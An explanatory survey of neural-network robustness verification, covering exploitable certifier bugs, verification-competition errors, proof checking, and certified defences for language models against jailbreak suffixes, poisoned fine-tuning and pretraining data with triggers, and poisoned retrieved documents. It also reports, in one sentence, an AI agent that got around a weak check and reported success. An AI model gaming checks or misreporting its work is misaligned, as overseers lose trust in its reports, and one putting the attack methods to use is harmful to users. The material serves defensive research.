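Leino and colleagues published a method for training and certifying robust networks in 2021. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the method's code that an attacker could use to obtain false certificates.

Like the certifier that Murray studied, Leino and colleagues' code certifies an input if its margin is larger than Lε, where ε is the Euclidean radius and L is the Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the margin can change. To get L, the code computes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplies these factors. ReLU never increases a distance, so the factors depend only on the weights. For the last layer, the factor is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors.

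In the two-input network used earlier to explain bounds, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which stretches every distance by √2. The two units are also the scores, so the labels' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their difference, (1, −1), has length √2, so L is √2 × √2 = 2. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 1, so the certifier approves any radius below 0.5. The check is exact in this case, because the two scores are equal at (1, 0.5), which is 0.5 away from the input.

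If L comes out too low, the certifier approves inputs that are not robust. Leino and colleagues' code estimated each layer's factor with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights and rescales it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. When the weights are very small, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length, and the estimate comes out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned about 0.0000094.

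Tobler and colleagues turned this into an attack. They trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. Then they repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel, so the true L stayed about the same, but the computed L became very small. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could publish such a model with a false claim of robustness, and a buyer who ran the certifier would see the claim confirmed.

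The second flaw was in how the code compared scores. It should have excluded only the top label, but it excluded every label tied with the top one. If all the scores were equal, there was nothing left to compare, and the certifier approved the input at any radius. An attacker who has the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and this search succeeded on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

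The third flaw came from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed L as exactly 0 and so approved everything.

Fixing the bugs would not have been enough, because the power method approaches the true factor from below. Even a correct program that stops after finitely many steps can return a value slightly too low.

### A replacement with a proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the certifier approves a list of scores at radius ε, then every input that produces those scores keeps its label under any change of at most ε.

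Their program uses Gram iteration to calculate an upper bound on each layer's factor. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never below the true factor. Each step multiplies the table by its own transpose, calculates the same quantity for the result, and takes a root to undo the multiplication. For the first layer of the two-input network, the bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, falling towards √2 ≈ 1.41. Every step gives a safe bound, so the program can stop at any point. It calculates in exact fractions, cuts long decimals to 16 places to keep the numbers manageable, and adds an allowance that is proved to cover what it cut.

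The table shows the networks tested. The shortfall is how far the certified accuracy was below the figure from Leino and colleagues' code on the same network.

| Dataset | Hidden units | Euclidean radius | Standard accuracy | Shortfall | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 0.03 points | 20 minutes |
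| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 0.22 points | 19 hours |

The program computes L once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds on a laptop. On MNIST, it certified 95.74% of the outputs. Attacks failed on 97.46%, so at most 1.72% of the outputs were robust but uncertified.

The proof therefore reduces certified accuracy almost not at all, but limiting the certifier to fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms reduces it a lot. On CIFAR-10, it reached 35.95% certified accuracy, while the best result from an unverified certifier at the same radius, with a more advanced network, was 78.1%.

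The proof still depends on Dafny being correct and on a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the team assumed without proving in Dafny. The theorem also assumes that the network computes with real numbers rather than floating-point numbers, a gap that Murray later addressed with a proved error margin.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition as having given incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample:

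| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v have no entries. The penalty for each error cancels 15 correct answers. Agate's total score was exactly 0, which suggests that penalties cannot push a score below zero. That would explain how NeuralSAT still finished fourth.

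The counts combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples. False proofs matter far more for security because they give users unjustified confidence, while invalid counterexamples only waste time. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor result partly to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples.

The counts may also miss false proofs, because a false proof counts as an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property.

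A verifier's answer can be correct even if its method doesn't prove it. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proved properties, because the properties were apparently true or nobody refuted them.

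### Benchmarks with known answers

To catch false proofs directly, Zhou and colleagues built tasks with hidden counterexamples. For each task, they chose a random point near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to give the wrong label there by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They kept a task only if two strong attacks failed to find any counterexample. One attack started from 1,000 random points and took 5,000 steps from each.

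Zhou and colleagues built 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the property being checked. A verifier that reports a proof for any task with a hidden counterexample must have a bug. They also included ordinary tasks so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

They found bugs in three of the four verifiers they tested:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave 10 false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small blocks of values with their averages. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.
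- The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them for vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could handle the transformers. Two tools can make the same mistake if both use a faulty component, such as the shared library, so their agreement does not confirm a result.

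The annual competition now includes tasks of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every one of them had a counterexample in 2025. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark tests for both kinds of error, using 100 networks that encode logic puzzles. Half of the puzzles have a solution and half don't, so the correct answer is always known. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers to score future competitions.

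These benchmarks can reveal bugs only in the operations they contain. The average-pooling error, for example, was in the version of α,β-CROWN that its developers entered in the 2024 competition.

### A verifier written mostly by AI

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, has no recorded error. Its two developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software built by instructing an AI, often without reading the code closely. They mostly used Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines most of the standard methods with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

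Its 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples are good evidence that it works on problems like those in the competition. But many of these benchmarks are public and date from earlier years, so an AI agent could test its code against them repeatedly. The results are weaker evidence that it works on networks with unusual layers, where the auto_LiRPA bug occurred. That bug also shows that years of human development do not guarantee a sound verifier. For both kinds of tool, users need evidence that does not depend on who wrote the code.

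One option is to have the AI prove its code correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language with a built-in prover. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and its results don't depend on who wrote the code. Some defects survived because the specifications did not rule them out. For example, one encoder was correct for only one set of parameters. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success.

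Fully proving a mature neural network verifier correct would be much harder. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it close to infeasible, because such tools are large libraries that run on several platforms. Researchers can prove single components correct, as *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does for a verifier called VeRAPAk. The partitioning engine is a useful component to start with, because if it leaves a gap when it splits a problem, the verifier never examines the inputs in that gap.

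### Proofs that a small program can check

One can check each of the verifier's answers instead of proving the verifier correct. This is easy when the verifier returns a counterexample, because anyone can run the network on it. When the verifier reports that a property holds, it must also produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

The two-input network again provides an example. Suppose the verifier reports that the margin h₁ − h₂ stays positive within 0.3 of (1, 0) in the infinity norm. It splits the problem into two cases, h₂ active and h₂ inactive. A counterexample in the active case would have to satisfy all of these:

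x₁ − x₂ ≤ h₁

h₁ ≤ h₂

h₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1

x₂ ≤ 0.3

Multiplying the last line by 2 and adding all four lines cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.4, which is false, so no counterexample exists in this case. The proof is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1 and 2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The inactive case has a similar list.

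*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. The procedure is as follows:

1. The verifier records its splits as a tree, with a branch for each case.
2. At the end of each branch, it stores the multipliers that rule out a counterexample. The linear solver produces them as it works.
3. If the verifier narrowed the range of a unit along the way, it stores a short proof of that too.
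4. The checker goes through the tree and recalculates every sum.

The checker only multiplies and adds, so it is much simpler than the verifier and less prone to rounding problems. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at the end of some branch and the user gets a warning. The check sometimes also fails when the conclusion is right but the proof is faulty.

The main overhead is proof size, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. In Marabou's encoding, an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU units has about 600 equations, so each branch may need up to 600 multipliers, and a tree with a million branches could take about 5 gigabytes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025)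 reduces proof size by deleting intermediate results that are not needed for the final contradictions.

The checker can have bugs as well. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later built a checker with its own machine-checked proof. The new checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

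*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) is a compromise. It combines Marabou with a solver for logic problems and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers can read. The checker used, Carcara, has not itself been proved correct, but it uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than the verifier. Over 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID gave one wrong answer, and the proof showed which steps could have caused it.

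Writing proofs can also shorten PICID's search. If the contradiction in one branch depends on only three of its 20 splits, the solver can skip every other branch that contains the same three. PICID was significantly faster than earlier tools that produce comparable proofs.

PICID's proofs start only after the verifier has read and simplified the problem, so a mistake at that stage would lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Such mistakes are a realistic concern because, until 2026, the competition's format for specifications had no precise syntax and each team wrote its own program to read it. The new version has a formal grammar, and teams can use shared software to read specifications.

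Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require every tool to produce proofs. Isac and colleagues say only a handful of verifiers can do this so far. Statistical guarantees, such as those from randomized smoothing, would need more groundwork because a checker would have to work with formal theories of probability.

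## Do any of these guarantees reach language models?

A proof about a classifier needs a set of inputs and a requirement on the output, and both are hard to write down for a language model. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No token lies halfway between two others, so an attacker can't change a prompt "by 2/255". Small edits can also reverse the meaning of a text, while a complete rewording may change nothing important. For example, deleting "not" from "do not take these pills with alcohol" produces dangerous advice.

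The attacker doesn't need to keep the change small either. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that someone who wants a forbidden answer doesn't care whether the prompt looks odd. A common attack adds about 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such endings. Harmful requests also don't have to resemble one another, so a ball around a few known examples would miss most of them.

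No formula defines a harmful answer. Engineers could list the turns that an ACAS Xu network must not advise in a given situation, but nobody can list every text that would help someone poison another person. Existing guarantees therefore cover simpler outputs, such as whether a filter flags a prompt.

### A verified filter

The 2026 verification competition included a text benchmark called safeNLP. Its two tasks are recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical queries, where a chatbot's bad advice could cause harm.

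The benchmark uses Sentence-BERT, a language model, to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers called an embedding. For each sentence that the filter should recognise, the benchmark uses variants made by changing characters, swapping words and having another language model rephrase the sentence. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants.

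This classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and about 4,200 parameters. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the language processing by converting the sentence into a vector, or the chatbot behind the filter.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 tasks, according to Ladner and colleagues. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. A proof has the opposite weakness, since a new paraphrase can land outside the box. *NLP Verification* (2024), which describes the method behind the benchmark, notes that boxes are imprecise and that one drawn around a whole class can also contain sentences from the other class. Much smaller regions may contain almost no real sentences.

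### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues avoid embeddings and work directly on the tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, turns any filter for harmful prompts into one that resists added text. Against text at the end of the prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

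Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it and the system rejects the prompt. With d = 20, the check takes 21 runs of the filter and covers all 10⁹⁴ possible endings.

The theorem guarantees that the system rejects attacked harmful requests at least as often as the filter flags unaltered ones, a rate that an ordinary test can measure. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model they instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held out for testing. Without erase-and-check, an attack that added 12 tokens cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

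The number of versions the filter must check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table shows this number when the filter receives a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of which the attacker may have added.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues could handle only a few scattered tokens. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking an average prompt took 4.6 seconds for up to four added tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. They also describe faster variants that check only some of the versions, but these have no guarantee.

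Each extra version gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake, and no theorem limits how often this happens. In tests against added endings, Llama 2 accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT at least 98%.

The guarantee covers only additions to a harmful request that the filter already detects. If the attacker replaces a word, translates the request or retells it as a story, no shortened version of the prompt matches the original request. A long role-play introduction can also exceed d. DistilBERT's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because its training examples came from the same collection as the test requests. The test was also small enough that a filter that misses 2.5% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of catching all 120. Finally, the theorem covers only the filter's label, so a prompt labelled safe can still lead the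 language model to give a harmful answer.

### Voting over altered prompts

Randomized smoothing also has versions for text, but they can't add Gaussian noise to words. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters each one, runs the language model on each copy and combines the results. The method works because the gibberish endings that attackers add to prompts usually stop working after a few random changes.

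SmoothLLM's original certificate relied on this fragility by assuming that an attack always fails once some number k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces that assumption with a probability of failure estimated from data. If an attack fails on each altered copy with probability 0.8, it fails on most of 11 copies 98.8% of the time. But if an attacker finds an ending that fails on only 40% of altered copies, the defence works about a quarter of the time. The certificate therefore depends on how fragile future attacks are, which data on existing attacks can't prove.

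Randomly removing text can give a guarantee without this assumption. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps the system's own instructions fixed and randomly removes parts of the user's text. If each shortened copy keeps 10 tokens out of 100 and the attacker has replaced 5 of the 100, about 58% of copies contain none of the attacker's tokens. The attack can then change the results on at most 42% of copies, so it cannot overturn a label that wins more than 92% of the vote. If the attacker has replaced 20 tokens, fewer than 10% of copies are free of them, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. The defender also has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words.

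*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that applies to any smoothing defence of this type. Its method needs only the model's answers, so it also works with models whose weights are secret.

All these defences rely on a separate filter or the language model's own refusals to catch harmful prompts or answers, so they inherit the errors of that check. If the check misses a type of harmful request even without an attack, voting over altered copies of the prompt will not fix that.

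### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Partitioning the training data and taking a vote, as Levine and Feizi did for images, can also protect text generation from poisoning. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, by Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker, distinguishes stability, which means that poisoning cannot change any token of an answer, from validity, which means that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output that the user has named.

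Suppose 50 models, each trained on its own part of the data, vote on the first word of an answer about cleaning. "You" gets 25 votes, "To" gets 24 and a harmful token gets one. A single bad training example could move a vote from "You" to "To" and change the winner, but either word could begin good advice. To make the harmful token win, an attacker has to take votes from both leading words. This requires 17 changes, which leave 18 votes against 16 and 16, or 16 changes if a tie goes the attacker's way. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates a lower bound on this number for any set of votes.

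Each token in a longer text depends on the ones before it, so if an attacker changes the first word, the votes on the original second word no longer matter. The models therefore vote on one token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. The whole text is only as stable as its least stable token. To check a harmful phrase, the algorithm gives the models the beginning of the phrase and calculates how many changes an attacker would need to make them continue it.

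The largest experiment tested an AI agent that chooses among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each part. They counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to the data, or 0.5% of it, to cause a different call. With 500 models, the method can certify at most about 250 changes, so the vote must have been nearly unanimous. As with images, rewriting an example counts as two changes.

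The 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning, so a certified choice can still be wrong. Answering took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 models in parallel would remove most of the delay but would not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median budget to 163.

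The guarantees were much weaker for preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 parts and three models with one to four billion parameters. With a run-off between the top two tokens, the certified stable part of an answer averaged about eight tokens against one changed example and about one token against nine. Validity lasted longer, with certificates ruling out known harmful answers for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and eight or nine tokens against nine.

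The models can also vote on phrases of several tokens at once, which takes fewer rounds of voting. But models that word the same idea differently then split their votes. In the tests with five-token phrases, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones, partly because many answers had become the same stock refusal.

### Certified budgets and measured attacks

The 249 changes in the tool-calling experiment are not comparable to the roughly 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models of every size tested in the October 2025 study of poisoning attacks. Those documents were part of the pretraining data, from which a model first learns language, while Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data for fine-tuning or preference training. All 500 of their models start from the same pretrained model and may all inherit any backdoor in it, so even a unanimous vote can't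 rule one out.

Protecting against 250 added pretraining documents with the plain vote would take at least 501 models, each pretrained on a separate part of the text. The attack needs about the same number of documents regardless of the size of the collection, so a larger collection would give each model more clean text. But each model would still learn from only about 0.2% of the collection, and every answer would require running all 501 models.

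Practical attacks can fall well short of the worst case that a certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack that altered 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen topic, such as a company, after a trigger phrase. For one model and topic, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. The success rate against the vote stayed below 6% in all their comparisons. No certificate covers an attack this large, so a better-designed attack might succeed more often.

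Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that adding clean data can activate poison that seemed harmless, so the amount of poison alone does not determine its effect. They told a model with eight billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

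Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two sets causes this. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list, so training tends to link German with the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, so including them tends to link German with the name instead. The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the share of misaligned answers with the trigger present rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when clean examples replaced most of the poisoned ones.

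This is consistent with the voting theorem, which covers every effect that a given number of changes could have. But it makes some informal checks unreliable. If someone trains a model on a suspicious dataset alone and sees nothing wrong, the data may still be unsafe to mix with other data.

The amounts of poison in these experiments were also far above the certified budgets. If 5,000 bad examples were spread over 500 parts, they would probably reach every part, and no certificate would apply. Smaller amounts had less effect. In an experiment with outdated bird names, a model trained on 600 poisoned examples among many clean ones answered in a 19th-century manner for 77.3% of prompts with the trigger, compared with 7.7% when there were 100 poisoned examples.

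### Retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. Someone who can edit one of those documents can influence the answer without access to the training data or the user's text.

Voting also works for language models, with documents in place of parts of the training data. Ghitu and Wicker describe two methods that Xiang and colleagues published in 2024. Both run the language model on each document separately, so a bad document cannot affect how the model processes the others. The first method collects keywords that appear in many of the separate answers and prompts the model to write a final answer from them. The second combines the next-token probabilities from the separate runs and writes a token only if its lead is large enough.

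Suppose the search returns ten documents, of which an attacker controls at most two. If the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least three answers, every keyword it keeps has support from at least one honest document. A correct keyword that eight of the original ten documents supported still appears in at least six answers, so the attacker can't remove it. The attacker may still influence which less common keywords pass the threshold, so a full certificate has to check every combination of those keywords.

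This kind of guarantee assumes a limit on the number of bad documents among the search results, not on their share of the whole collection. An attacker can write several pages that closely match an expected question, and these may fill most of the ten places. Reading documents separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from more than one.

### Proofs about transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size. Transformers combine information from different tokens in a step called attention. The model computes how much weight to give each token by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. Simple methods such as interval arithmetic give loose bounds on these products because they treat the two factors as independent. For example, if q lies between −1 and 1, then q × q lies between 0 and 1,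 but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

The attention weights also add up to 1, and a verifier that ignores this loses precision. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges alone would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But since the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.1, the second is at most 0.4, so the first token always gets the most attention.

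The transformers in the verification competition are image classifiers with two or three layers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verification tasks use a perturbation radius of 1/255.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied more precise bounds to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They allowed every number in the tokens' embeddings to change by up to 0.002 and checked whether the model's most likely next token could change. For 45 of 50 inputs, no other token among the 20 most likely could overtake the first. They could certify 20 of the 50 inputs against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each input took about 18 seconds.

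These certificates do not protect against someone who types a different prompt. The permitted change is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates cover no text other than the original. The results are also not full proofs. Zhang and colleagues estimate one source of error by sampling and double the estimate as a safety margin, because their proved limit on that error is looser. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they report certificates only for attention in an early layer, and each input took about 45 minutes.

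Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use sets that contain real sentences made by replacing words with synonyms. They state that verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, so they verify one layer at a time. For each layer, they build a set around the values the altered sentences produce there, instead of proving which values can reach that layer.

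Ladner and Althoff verify a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers attach to a layer of a model to translate its activity into features people can read. An auditor might check whether features related to weapons are active. Ladner and Althoff prove a limit on how far the autoencoder's version of the activity can differ from the original. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind lowered this limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even so, of the 20 strongest features, they could prove only two or three certain to stay among the strongest when the input words changed.

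Part of the reason is that GPT-2 itself is unstable. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the model's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. No verifier can prove that the prediction is stable in those cases, because it isn't. Many of the changes may be harmless, such as starting an answer with "To" instead of "You", but a proof that rules out only the harmful changes would need a precise definition of harm.
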